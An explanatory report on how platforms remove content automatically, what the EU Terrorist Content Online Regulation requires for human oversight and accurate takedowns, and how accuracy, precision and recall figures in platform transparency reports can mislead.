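# Human oversight of automated content removal and the duty to make takedown decisions accurate and well-founded

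## How automated removal works and where people enter it

In content moderation, online services find material that breaks the law or their own rules and then remove it, hide it or limit its spread. A hosting provider, such as a social network or a video site, stores content at its users' request and can receive millions of items a day, far more than its staff could review. Large providers therefore use software to find much of such material, and some also use it to do most of the removal.

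Legislators have encouraged automated removal and attached conditions to it. The clearest condition is in the European Union's 2021 Regulation on terrorist content online, which requires providers that use technical tools against such content to have safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification, to make sure the results are accurate. The 2018 draft referred to decisions that are "accurate and well-founded". Rules on copyright, data protection and online safety in the EU, the UK and India include related requirements. What such wording can require depends on what the software does and where a person could step in.

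### One upload, from posting to reinstatement

Suppose a journalist posts a two-minute video that includes thirty seconds of an armed group's propaganda film, with her voiceover explaining how the group recruits teenagers. Services differ in what happens next, but *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview that the UK communications regulator Ofcom wrote after talks with six providers, describes a sequence that broadly fits large services.

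The first check is hash matching. Software computes a fingerprint (a "hash") of the uploaded file and compares it with the fingerprints of items that someone has already judged unlawful or forbidden. If it matches one, the service blocks publication without anyone looking at the upload. In the journalist's case, say, her editing has changed the file enough that it doesn't match.

The service then publishes the content, typically within seconds and again without a human check. A few services have people screen everything before publication, a practice Ofcom calls uncommon. Its examples are the adult site Pornhub and the children's app Lego Life.

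Next, a classifier, a model that analyses pictures, sound and text, scores how likely the item is to belong to a forbidden category. It might score the journalist's video 0.96 for terrorist content. On some services this happens just before publication. Staff have already set the thresholds that determine what happens at each score. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate speech classifiers that send an item to a reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one. If the upper threshold is 0.95 and the lower one 0.70 (invented figures), the journalist's video is removed seconds after she posts it, without anyone having watched it.

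With a score of 0.90, the video would have joined a queue for a human moderator instead. It might well have stayed online while it waited, perhaps with reduced visibility. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks queued items by how likely they are to violate its policies, how fast users are sharing them and how severe the harm could be. A moderator then checks the video against the provider's policy and removes it or leaves it up.

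All this depends on a moderator who understands the language. For the second half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram together reported 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. These figures come from *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the platforms' transparency reports by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati.

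With two thresholds, reviewers get the items with middling scores. If a harmless item scores very high, the system removes it without human review, and the mistake may go unnoticed unless the user complains.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the general law of 2022 on online services, a provider that removes content has to send the user a "statement of reasons", and online platforms also send it to the European Commission's public database, as *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) explains. The statement has to disclose any use of automated means. Software can fill it in and send it with no person involved.

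Now the journalist can complain, and she may get her first chance to explain what the video was for. According to Ofcom, a moderator then looks at the item again and either restores it or upholds the removal. Providers sometimes restore items without any complaint, for instance after finding a fault that caused many wrong removals. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati could not establish from the platforms' reports whether people or algorithms had handled the complaints. It found median handling times that ranged from 12 minutes at Instagram to more than four days at X. LinkedIn reversed its decision wholly or partly in 69% of complaints, TikTok in 46% and X in 6%, though three in four complaints to X never reached a decision.

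The number of reinstated videos can be large. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide between October and December 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

If the provider's policy allows news reporting, the journalist's video was a false positive, meaning an item that the system flagged or removed although it isn't in the forbidden category. A false negative is an item that is in the category but stays up, such as an uncut copy of the propaganda film that scores only 0.60. Raising the threshold keeps more journalists' videos online, but also more propaganda, and lowering it does the reverse. As long as some harmless items score higher than some forbidden ones, no threshold can eliminate both errors.

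The person who decides how confident a filter must be before it removes a post is usually not a reviewer, yet one such decision changes the outcome for more posts than a moderator will see in a career. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali).

### What each technique has to go on

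Hash matching is the oldest and narrowest of the widely used techniques. Kayyali traces its development through three systems. YouTube introduced Content ID in 2007 to find copyrighted material. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to detect child sexual abuse images. In 2016, Microsoft, YouTube, Google and Facebook announced a shared database of terrorist material. All three systems find copies or near-copies. The fingerprint comes from the file alone, so it carries no information about the caption, the account or the reason for posting. If the journalist had uploaded the propaganda clip unedited and put her analysis in the text beside it, the clip would have matched just as it would if a recruiter had posted it.

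Hash matching does not guarantee that a person has judged the original material, although its usual defence is that the software only repeats a judgement a person has already made. Kayyali writes that when platforms detect child abuse material by AI, they are likely to take it down immediately and then share its hash with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and other platforms can then match against it. Whether a person looked at the original depends on how those who maintain the hash list run it.

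A trained classifier can flag material that nobody has seen before. Its developers give it many examples labelled by people, and training adjusts the model so that its scores match those labels as closely as possible. Its score for new material then measures how much that material resembles the examples.

Most providers keep the details of their automated systems secret, but much of the social network Bluesky's system is public, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) examines it. Bluesky sends each image to a commercial classifier, Hive, which returns scores between 0 and 1 for about a hundred visual concepts. A separate program, Automod, then applies fixed rules to some of these scores and ignores the others, however high they are. For example, a score of at least 0.96 for self-harm produces the label "self-harm", and by default the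 app puts a warning in front of the post.

The rules date from code that Bluesky published in 2024 and may have changed since. Still, when Singh and colleagues ran Automod on 336 image posts that Bluesky had labelled, it flagged 311 of them. Among 336 unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, they found 36 that their annotators judged unsafe but both Bluesky and Automod had missed. In 14 of these, the high scores belonged to concepts for which Automod has no rule. In the other 22, the classifier detected the problem but a relevant score fell below the threshold, so a person would have to change the rules, rather than review more posts, to correct such misses.

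The audit's delay figures also suggest how software and people divide the work. The median delay between a post and its label was under ten seconds for "porn", 8.4 days for "rude" and 13 days for "intolerant". Delay is only a proxy for human work, but Bluesky's transparency report confirms that staff apply the "rude" and "intolerant" labels by hand. Nearly all posts labelled "rude" were replies, and a reader can seldom tell whether a reply is abuse or banter between friends without reading what came before it.

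Language models are the newest of these tools. A provider can give a model its written policy and an item, and ask whether the item breaks the policy. To change the rule, the provider edits the policy, whereas a conventional classifier may need a new set of labelled examples. The provider can also include the thread, the caption or a description of the account, which gives the model some of the context that a fingerprint leaves out. This could matter a good deal for the journalist, since the input would include a transcript of her commentary. But if nobody tells the model who she is or what her channel usually covers, those facts will not affect the result. The same is true of a human moderator who sees only the clip.

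Meta said in January 2025 that it had begun using language models to give a "second opinion" on some content before acting. In the older arrangement, a person gave the second opinion. Kayyali reports that some researchers argue such models could apply many policies at once with greater accuracy, and adds that they can also reproduce and amplify social biases.

### What sets a removal off

A removal can begin in three ways. An authority can send a removal order, which legally requires the provider to take down an identified item, within one hour under the EU terrorist content rules. A user or an organisation can send a notice that an item is illegal or against the rules, and under the Digital Services Act notices from "trusted flaggers", bodies with recognised expertise, get priority. The provider can also find the item itself, through what this field calls proactive measures. Someone outside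 the company has normally looked at the item before sending an order or a notice, although a user who sends a notice may know little law. When the provider's own software finds the item, possibly nobody has looked at it.

Platforms take by far the most action on content they detect themselves. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the transparency reports of eight large platforms for July to December 2025. In total, the platforms reported about 794 million own-initiative actions under their terms of service and about 1.2 million actions after notices of illegal content, or roughly 1.5 notice-based actions for every thousand own-initiative ones.

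The comparison is rough because the own-initiative figure includes suspended accounts and reduced visibility as well as removals, while the notice figure leaves out many ordinary reports that users make inside the apps. At TikTok and Pinterest, more than half of the own-initiative actions only limited who could see an item. Even if the notice figure were a hundred times too low, platforms' own detection would still account for far more actions. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions were based on their own terms and conditions, according to Commission figures that Stieffatre reported for the news agency Agence Europe.

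How much removal happens without a person is harder to determine, because the platforms describe their work in incompatible ways. The table compares what five of them entered in the EU database with other evidence that Trujillo and colleagues gathered. The TikTok figure in the last column comes from the company's own report, as cited by the trade site Social Media Today.

| Platform | Own-initiative actions, July–December 2025 | Automation according to its database entries | Other evidence |
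|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 91% fully automated | Own report: 93.8% of violating content handled without human review |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 99% found manually, then decided partly by automation | Own report: very high share solely automated |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | None fully automated | Own report: extensive automated moderation |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | None fully automated | Own report: extensive automated moderation |
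| X | 20.9 million | Almost all manual | Action almost always on the day of posting |

TikTok's two figures count somewhat different things but roughly agree, and the automated share is rising slowly. For the first half of 2026, the company reported about 104 million removals in the EU, 94.1% of them automated and without human review, as Social Media Today also reported. Unusually, X's database entries cover only about 220,000 decisions on illegal content that followed notices, and none of the 20.9 million actions it took on its own initiative. X marked practically all of these entries as involving no automation even though it acted almost immediately, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

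Some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the word "automated". If a moderator judges one image and software then removes ten thousand copies, a provider could call the removal of the copies automated, partly automated or the work of a person. Pinterest's entries are consistent with such a practice, though the data cannot confirm it. Trujillo and colleagues ask the Commission for firmer definitions of full, partial and no automation. The Commission and the platforms discussed inconsistencies in the reporting on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. Until they resolve these inconsistencies, a low reported share of automation is weak evidence that people reviewed the removed content.

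The journalist's video is offline, and nobody had watched it when the system removed it. People wrote the policy, labelled the training examples and picked the threshold, and one of them may watch the video if she complains. What must a person do for an automated removal to be acceptable?

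## The duty in the EU terrorist content rules, from draft to law

EU law states this duty for terrorist content in a single sentence, which took legislators more than two and a half years to settle. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal in September 2018, and the European Parliament adopted its amendments in April 2019. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then negotiated the final text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which has applied since June 2022. The final duty omits the word "well-founded" and a special rule for content that depends on its context. It also binds far fewer companies than the proposed one, which has probably mattered more than the changes in wording.

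### What the Commission proposed

Article 6 of the proposal required all hosting providers to take proactive measures "where appropriate". National authorities could press a provider to do more once a removal order against it had become final, meaning that the deadline for an appeal had passed or an appeal had failed. The authority then had to ask the provider to report, within three months and every year after that, on how it kept removed content from coming back and how it detected new terrorist content, "including by using automated tools". If the authority considered the measures insufficient, it could ask for others, and if they had not reached an agreement after three months, it could impose them. It had to consider the provider's economic capacity and the users' rights, but the article did not prevent it from imposing an automated filter.

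Article 9 required providers that used automated tools under the Regulation on content they stored to have safeguards ensuring that their decisions, in particular decisions to remove content, were "accurate and well-founded". These safeguards had to include human oversight and verification "where appropriate". They always had to include them if nobody could tell whether an item was terrorist content without examining its context closely.

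"Accurate" and "well-founded" cover different failures. Suppose a filter removes every video that shows the flag of a certain armed group. When it removes a recruitment film, the decision is accurate, because the film is forbidden. But the filter would also have removed a news report that showed the flag, so the flag alone doesn't justify the removal, and the decision isn't well-founded. A decision can also be well-founded but wrong, as when a moderator checks a video carefully and leaves it up because of a convincingly forged press card.

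The rule about context would have made human checks compulsory in some cases and left them to the provider's judgement in others. Its weak point is that a person or program has to recognise which items require a check. The journalist's video scored 0.96, and that score doesn't show that the missing fact is who posted it. To comply, a provider would have needed a separate way to identify such items, such as sending everything from news accounts to a reviewer. The proposal left the choice of method to the provider.

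### Parliament's amendments and the compromise

Parliament kept the words "accurate and well-founded" but changed much of the text around them. It replaced "proactive measures" with "specific measures" and removed authorities' power to impose automated tools or general monitoring (a duty to check everything users post). Parliament also wanted the law to exclude material with an educational, artistic, journalistic or research purpose.

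In the paragraph on human oversight, Parliament's version replaced both "where appropriate" and the rule about context with human verification of whether a removal was appropriate, with particular regard to freedom of expression. The context rule thus first disappeared in an amendment that, on its face, extended human checking to all cases. Its absence from the final law therefore does not prove that the legislators thought context could be assessed without human review.

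The compromise followed Parliament on automated tools and on the name "specific measures", but it dropped "well-founded" and Parliament's fuller description of the human check. It moved the safeguards into Article 5(3) and explained them in recitals 23 to 25. Courts use recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own.

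| | Commission proposal, 2018 (Articles 6 and 9) | Final Regulation, 2021 (Article 5, recitals 23–25) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Any provider that uses automated tools under the Regulation | A provider that an authority has found "exposed" to terrorist content |
| What brings it into play | "Automated tools" applied to stored content | Specific measures that involve "technical measures" |
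| Standard | Decisions that are "accurate and well-founded" | "Accuracy", and no removal of material that is not terrorist content |
| Human part | Oversight and verification where appropriate, and always where the category depends on a detailed look at context | Oversight and verification "in particular", with no separate rule for context |
| Compulsory automation | Possible, since the authority could impose measures | Excluded |
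| Reporting on human checks | Part of the provider's report under Article 6 | Mentioned only in recital 24 |

### What Article 5(3) requires

The clause comes at the end of Article 5(3) and applies where specific measures "involve the use of technical measures". The Regulation does not define that phrase. Hash matching, trained classifiers and language models clearly fit it. The phrase is probably slightly broader than "automated tools", since it could also cover a list of blocked web addresses that staff maintain by hand. Safeguards are still required when a moderator makes the final decision if software selects what the moderator sees, because the measure then involves technical means.

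There is some doubt whether the duty covers uploads that a filter blocks before publication. The draft covered content that providers "store", which might have excluded them. The final text has no such limit, but one of its aims is to avoid the "removal" of material that isn't terrorist content, and a file that was never published has not, strictly speaking, been removed. The other aim, accuracy, applies equally to blocked and removed uploads, so the better view is that the duty covers both.

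The safeguards must be "appropriate and effective", in particular "through human oversight and verification". Recital 24 implies that a provider using automated means needs some human oversight, since the authority should determine whether the provider "has the necessary capacity for human oversight and verification". This makes it hard to argue that "in particular" only introduces an example and that a well-tested model without human oversight would be enough. Recital 23 does include the words "where appropriate", but a recital cannot remove a requirement in the article.

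The clause is much less clear about how much human checking it requires. It does not require a person to see each item before removal, and "capacity" is a property of an organisation. The draft's plural "verifications" suggests checks of individual results, while the singular in the final article could equally mean a process of checking samples. But this change is weak evidence, and recital 23 keeps the plural. The most defensible reading is that an exposed provider must have enough people supervising the system and checking at least some of its results to make the safeguard effective. Having enough reviewers would arguably not be an effective safeguard if they approved whatever the software flagged.

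Since no filter avoids every error, an authority also has to read "ensure accuracy" in the clause as requiring some level of accuracy rather than perfection, but the Regulation gives no figure for that level. Providers' annual transparency reports under Article 7 must include the number of items removed, the outcome of complaints and the number of items reinstated. They need not include an error rate or the share of removals that a person checked.

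Article 5(8) adds that specific measures "shall not include an obligation to use automated tools". Even when an authority finds a provider's measures inadequate, the provider chooses what to do instead. Under the draft, a state could have ordered it to use a filter. But the measures still have to be effective, and a large service could hardly meet that requirement with staff alone. The provision mainly settles who is responsible for automated removals. A provider whose automated tool removes a news report can't argue that Article 5 required it to use the tool.

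### Whether "well-founded" survives without the word

The definition of terrorist content can restore much of the lost requirement. Under Article 1(3), material disseminated for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism, is not terrorist content. The article adds: "An assessment shall determine the true purpose of that dissemination". Because the definition depends on purpose, one of two identical files can be terrorist content while the other is not, and a provider that ignores purpose will classify such files correctly only by luck. If the provider has to ensure accuracy, it therefore has to find out something about purpose.

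Recitals 11 and 12 support this. Authorities and providers should consider the wording of statements, their context and their potential to cause harm. Removal decisions should also take journalistic standards into account when the person who posted the material has editorial responsibility. This is close to a list of the facts that a well-founded decision about the journalist's video would have to rest on.

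Article 1(3) of the final text requires an assessment but does not specify who or what makes it, or when. The draft required a person in exactly these cases. A provider could now argue that a language model given the transcript and a description of the account has assessed the purpose, or that the assessment may wait until the user complains. It could not plausibly argue that a hash match assesses the purpose, because a match depends on the file alone.

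The duty of diligence fills some of the remaining gap. Article 5(3)(d) requires exposed providers to apply their specific measures "in a diligent and non-discriminatory manner", and recital 23 adds that they should act with due diligence to avoid erroneous removals. Diligence concerns the care a provider takes, so a provider can breach the duty even when a removal turns out to be right by accident. The flag filter from the earlier example would be hard to defend as diligent even in a month when nobody posted a news report. A provider whose classifier made most of its mistakes on Arabic-language journalism might fail the requirement not to discriminate, even if the classifier's overall accuracy was good.

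Still, a duty of diligence helps the individual user less. The draft required decisions to be "well-founded", so a user could have argued that the decision to remove a particular video had no sufficient basis. Article 5(3) requires diligence in how a provider applies its measures, so the provider can answer that it applies them carefully on the whole and that the video was an exception.

Another part of the Regulation does contain a duty to give reasons. Under Article 3(4), an authority's order to remove a single item must include "a sufficiently detailed statement of reasons" and a reference to the type of terrorist content concerned. When a provider removes items through its own measures, it should, under recital 34, explain its reasons to a user who asks for them. The provider may therefore not have to state its reasons until after the removal, whereas the authority must do so beforehand.

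On balance, the final law still requires a factual basis for takedown decisions, but only by inference from several provisions, and a provider could contest each step of that inference. The law no longer has a rule guaranteeing human review in cases that depend on context. To argue that such review is still required, a lawyer would have to show that no safeguard without a person is "effective" for this kind of content, which depends on evidence about how well people and machines perform.

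### Who has to comply

All of this applies only to providers with the legal status of being "exposed to terrorist content". A provider acquires this status when the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment or legal representative decides that it is exposed and notifies it. The decision must be based on objective factors, such as the provider having received two or more final removal orders in the previous 12 months (Article 5(4)).

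Two orders in a year could indicate a serious problem at a small file-sharing site, but they indicate very little about a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Almost any large social network could meet the test. The words "such as" in Article 5(4) also allow an authority to rely on other factors.

The provider must report on the specific measures it has taken and plans to take within three months of the decision, and every year after that. If the authority finds the measures, including the safeguards, inadequate, it must issue a further decision under Article 5(6) requiring the provider to correct them. The provider can request a review of its status at any time.

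A provider without the status has none of these duties. Article 5(3) does not apply to it even if it scans every upload for terrorist content, removes whatever its classifier selects and employs no reviewers. The draft was broader because its Article 6 addressed all providers and its Article 9 applied whenever a provider used automated tools.

The clause has a second limit, even for exposed providers. Platforms base nearly all their moderation decisions on their own terms and conditions, which commonly forbid more than the law does, such as any praise of a listed organisation. If software removes a post that praises such a group but creates no danger of an attack, the post may not be terrorist content in the legal sense, but the provider can say that it made no error because it applied its own rule correctly.

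Article 5(1) requires exposed providers to include provisions against terrorist content in their terms, and to apply them diligently and "with a view to avoiding the removal of material which is not terrorist content". If a platform uses a broad rule on dangerous organisations as its provision against terrorist content, an authority could hold the platform to that standard. The platform can respond that the rule also serves other purposes, and several passages of the Regulation support that argument. Under Article 4(7), for instance, a provider must reinstate content when an authority finds that a removal order from another country infringed the law, but it may still enforce its own terms against the same content. In practice, most removals under a provider's own terms are therefore not held to this accuracy requirement, although the Digital Services Act has its own rules for them.

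Public authorities also use this route for much of their work. Besides removal orders, they use referrals, which alert a provider to an item and leave the provider to decide whether the item breaks its terms. The draft had a separate article on referrals. The final Regulation does not, but recital 40 keeps them available. Between July 2023 and October 2026, member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders and almost 190,000 referrals, or about 55 referrals for every order, according to the Commission's evaluation as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). A referral at least means that an official has flagged the item, but unlike an order, it does not require the official to establish that the item is terrorist content.

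### The designations so far

The safeguards clause bound no provider for the first year and a half after the Regulation began to apply, because no authority had designated a provider as exposed to terrorist content by the end of 2023.

Ireland, where many large platforms have their EU headquarters, began issuing decisions in late 2024. Its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, found TikTok, X and Instagram exposed to terrorist content on 13 November and made a further decision on 16 December, according to its web page *Terrorist Content Online Regulation*. The December decision concerned Facebook. In September and October 2025, the regulator also found Pinterest and WhatsApp's Channels feature, which lets users broadcast messages to followers, to be exposed.

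These decisions make Article 5(3) apply. They cover services that remove content automatically on a very large scale, though only a small part of that content can have concerned terrorism.

The regulator has not yet made public in any detail what it expects of the providers' safeguards. In its transparency report for 2024, Coimisiún na Meán (2025) recorded no decision under Article 5(6), which is unsurprising because the providers' first reports were not due until 2025. In October 2025, eleven months after the first designations, the regulator was still meeting the four services it had designated in 2024 and seeking more information on their measures, according to *Further determinations made under Terrorist Content Online Regulation (TCOR)* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). Such private supervision can achieve a good deal, but it does not give other providers or users a standard they can look up.

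The Netherlands has not designated any provider as exposed to terrorist content. The justice ministry's research centre, the WODC, examined the work of the ATKM, the Dutch authority for online terrorist and child sexual abuse material, in its *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026). The evaluators reviewed documents, conducted 28 interviews and compared the Dutch arrangements with those in Germany, Ireland and Sweden. They found that the ATKM had made no exposure decisions because there was no clear and uniform framework for making them or for judging the measures that providers would then take. They called this a missed opportunity and recommended that the ATKM develop such a framework, preferably with other European authorities, and ask for clarification at EU level.

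The gap in the text has therefore led to a gap in enforcement. An authority that doesn't know how to tell adequate safeguards from inadequate ones has a reason to avoid starting a procedure that would eventually require it to do so.

The ATKM relies on removal orders instead, and how it prepares them is a useful comparison for automated removal. Specialised staff search for terrorist content by hand. More than one reviewer normally assesses each item, and they consider its context and the poster's freedom of expression. The ATKM estimates that about three-quarters of the content it flags never leads to an order, because the content is extremist expression that doesn't clearly meet the definition or because it has gone offline in the meantime. The estimate combines the two reasons, so it isn't a false positive rate. But it does suggest that even specialists find a lot of material that seems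 to qualify and, on closer inspection, doesn't clearly do so.

The ATKM issues few enough orders to take this kind of care. It issued about 330 in 2024 and 2025 combined, around a fifth of the EU total. WODC found no sign of structural errors or of systematic removal of lawful content. However, nobody had lodged an objection or appeal, so no court has tested how the ATKM interprets the definition. WODC's finding also covers only the ATKM's orders, not the providers' filters.

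The evaluators want the ATKM to automate its searches as well, because manual searching is its main bottleneck. Software would find the items, and officials would still assess them and sign the orders. Article 5(3) would not apply, because it binds providers. The duty to state reasons would still apply, and an official can hardly write a sufficiently detailed statement of reasons without looking at the item.

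### The Commission's evaluation and the question of revision

The Commission was due to evaluate the Regulation within three years of its entry into force in June 2021, but did so in November 2026, more than two years late. InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026), an entry in a Spanish university's collection of EU documents, lists the evaluation as COM(2026) 643 and dates it 26 November. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission adopted it on 30 November.

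The Commission concluded that the rules had proved effective against terrorism and extremism online, according to *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Its main figure is that content came down in 92% of the cases in which an authority had issued a removal order, based on data up to April 2025. This figure measures compliance with orders, not whether the orders were correct, and it doesn't cover what providers remove on their own initiative.

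Recital 49 called for the evaluation to examine "the effectiveness of safeguard mechanisms" and the effects on freedom of expression. That would have been difficult to do well for Article 5(3), because the earliest known Irish designations were only two years old. The press accounts of the evaluation include no finding on human oversight or on the accuracy of automated removal.

In February 2026 the European Commission's agenda against terrorism, *ProtectEU* (2026), announced that the Commission would "explore" a revision of the Regulation on the basis of the evaluation. It mentioned strengthening the Regulation and, where possible, simplifying it while preserving the safeguards for fundamental rights. As of early December 2026 the Commission has not proposed a new text, so the 2021 wording stands.

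The number of orders is growing. The February agenda gave a total of 2,032 by December 2025, and the later count was more than 3,400. If both counts start from the same date, the authorities issued about 1,400 orders in the first ten months of 2026. More orders mean more providers with two final orders in a year, whom an authority could then designate.

The agenda also calls for Europol, the EU's police agency, to build a shared database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist content, including content removed under the Regulation. Authorities and hosting providers could use it to find and remove copies across many services. This could affect automated removal sooner than any amendment. An official may have carefully assessed the original, but that assessment concerned one person's purpose in posting it. A reporter may later post the same file for a different purpose, which matters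 under Article 1(3). Article 5(3) will require safeguards for such cases from exposed providers that use the database, but not from other providers.

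## What "accurate" means and how it can be measured

Article 5(3) requires an exposed provider to "ensure accuracy" but does not specify how to calculate it. The choice of calculation can determine whether a safeguard looks effective, because a filter can classify 99.9% of posts correctly even when nine out of ten of the posts it removes are harmless.

### Four measures of one filter

Suppose users upload 10 million posts to a service, and 1,000 of them are terrorist content. A classifier flags 95% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of all the other posts, and the provider removes every flagged post. The provider removes 950 posts that are terrorist content (true positives, or TP) and misses 50 (false negatives, FN). It also removes 9,999 posts that are not terrorist content (false positives, FP) and leaves up the remaining 9,989,001 (true negatives, TN). The usual measures of accuracy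 are ratios calculated from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 9,989,951 / 10,000,000 = 99.9% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 950 / 10,949 = 8.7% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 9,999 / 9,999,000 = 0.1% |

Accuracy is high because nearly all posts are harmless and the classifier leaves nearly all of those up. Switching the classifier off would raise accuracy to 99.99%, because the provider would make 1,000 errors instead of 10,049. An authority that judged safeguards by accuracy would have to prefer no filter to one that catches 95% of terrorist posts.

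Precision matters most to someone whose post has been removed, since it is the chance that a removed post was terrorist content. It is easily confused with the false positive rate, which is the share of all harmless posts that are wrongly flagged. With almost ten million harmless posts, a false positive rate of 0.1% still produces ten times as many wrongly flagged posts as there are terrorist posts. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the provider would need to cut that rate to about 0.001%. Alternatively, a person could check the 10,949 flagged posts, but this would improve precision only to the extent that they recognised the harmless ones.

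Precision also depends on how rare the forbidden material is. If the developer tests the same classifier on 1,000 terrorist posts and 1,000 harmless ones, it will flag 950 terrorist posts and about one harmless post, so its precision is 99.9%. The developer could truthfully advertise that figure even though nine out of ten of the tool's flags will be wrong in use. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the test items.

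The effect also appears in real data. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. Human annotators had labelled about 100,000 of the comments toxic. The filter found only a third of these, and 42% of the comments it removed weren't toxic, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%.

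Wei and his co-authors argue that "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act should mean precision and recall, reported separately. A false positive interferes with someone's freedom of expression, while a false negative can leave hate speech online, and a single combined score doesn't show which error a platform is making. The argument also applies well to the terrorist content rules, because one stated aim of Article 5(3) is to avoid removing material that isn't terrorist content. That aim concerns only false positives, so a provider could hardly show that it meets the aim with a figure made up almost entirely of true negatives.

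All four measures describe a system's performance over many posts, whereas a decision about one post is either right or wrong. If the journalist complains and the provider replies that its system is 99.9% accurate, that gives her no reason to think it was right about her video. On the example's figures, the odds are about ten to one that the removal was a mistake, before anyone has looked at the video. To judge her case, somebody has to watch it and find out why she posted it. One wrongly removed video doesn't prove that the system is bad either, since every filter makes some errors, so somebody has to judge the system by counting errors across a large number of posts.

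### What the platforms reported for 2025

Under Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act, providers must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42(2)(c) requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) added a common template with rows for accuracy, precision and recall, which the largest platforms first had to use for July to December 2025. They must give separate figures for each moderation system and justify their choice of indicators in a comments column.

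The template contains no formulas and lets the provider choose the test items and the people who decide whether a removal was correct. One instruction is to report recall "for automatically removed content", which is hard to make sense of because recall depends on the items that a system failed to remove.

Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures from the first reports. The last column of the table below is an inference from the other three. Let *S* be the share of tested items that really broke the rules. Missed violations then make up *S* × (1 − recall) of the tested items, and wrongly flagged items make up *S* × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. Together these are all the errors, or 1 − accuracy, which gives

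*S* = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

The result holds if a platform calculated all three figures on the same items. The ranges allow for rounding.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among tested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
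| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Over 100%, so impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | About 1.1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

Facebook's systems had an accuracy of 1.00 but missed nearly half of the violations, for the same reason as the invented classifier. Their precision was 0.96, which means that 4% of the actions it covers were wrong. If that rate held for all 171.8 million actions Facebook took on its own initiative in those six months, almost seven million of them would be mistakes. The true number could be quite different, because the precision figure may cover only some of these actions.

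On YouTube, a recall of 0.0015 means that the systems caught 15 of every 10,000 violations in user content. Their accuracy was 98.92%, the same as YouTube would have achieved by removing nothing. For advertisements, YouTube reported that its systems caught practically all violations. Trujillo and colleagues consider this contrast a reason to doubt that the two figures are comparable. YouTube seems more likely to have counted different things than to have tools that are about 670 times better at detecting violations in advertisements than in user content.

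Violations apparently made up about three-quarters of the items that X tested and nearly all of those that TikTok tested. No large social network consists mostly of forbidden posts, so these companies probably tested their systems on items that a tool or a user had already flagged. If so, their recall figures leave out violations that were never flagged. TikTok could have scored 96% for accuracy by removing every item in its test, compared with the 91.8% it reported. Facebook's much lower recall may therefore be due to a harder test rather than a worse filter.

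Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84, but these figures cannot all describe the same set of items. With that precision and recall, accuracy can't fall below about 0.89, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have averaged results from several systems or countries in different ways. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every report against formal rules before publication. They intend these checks to catch formatting errors, but the same software could also catch impossible combinations like this one.

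An authority supervising providers under the terrorist content rules would learn little from any of these numbers, because they cover all kinds of violation, from spam to nudity. The template has separate rows for types of file (image, audio, video or text) but not for types of violation. A platform that is excellent at removing spam could be poor at telling propaganda from news with little effect on its overall precision.

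### Averages and languages

The breakdown by language was incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn 22 and X seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Trujillo and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about LinkedIn, which they also list among the platforms that reported by country. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content and used the country as a substitute. Country is a poor substitute for language in Belgium, which has three official languages, and for people who post in Arabic from Germany.

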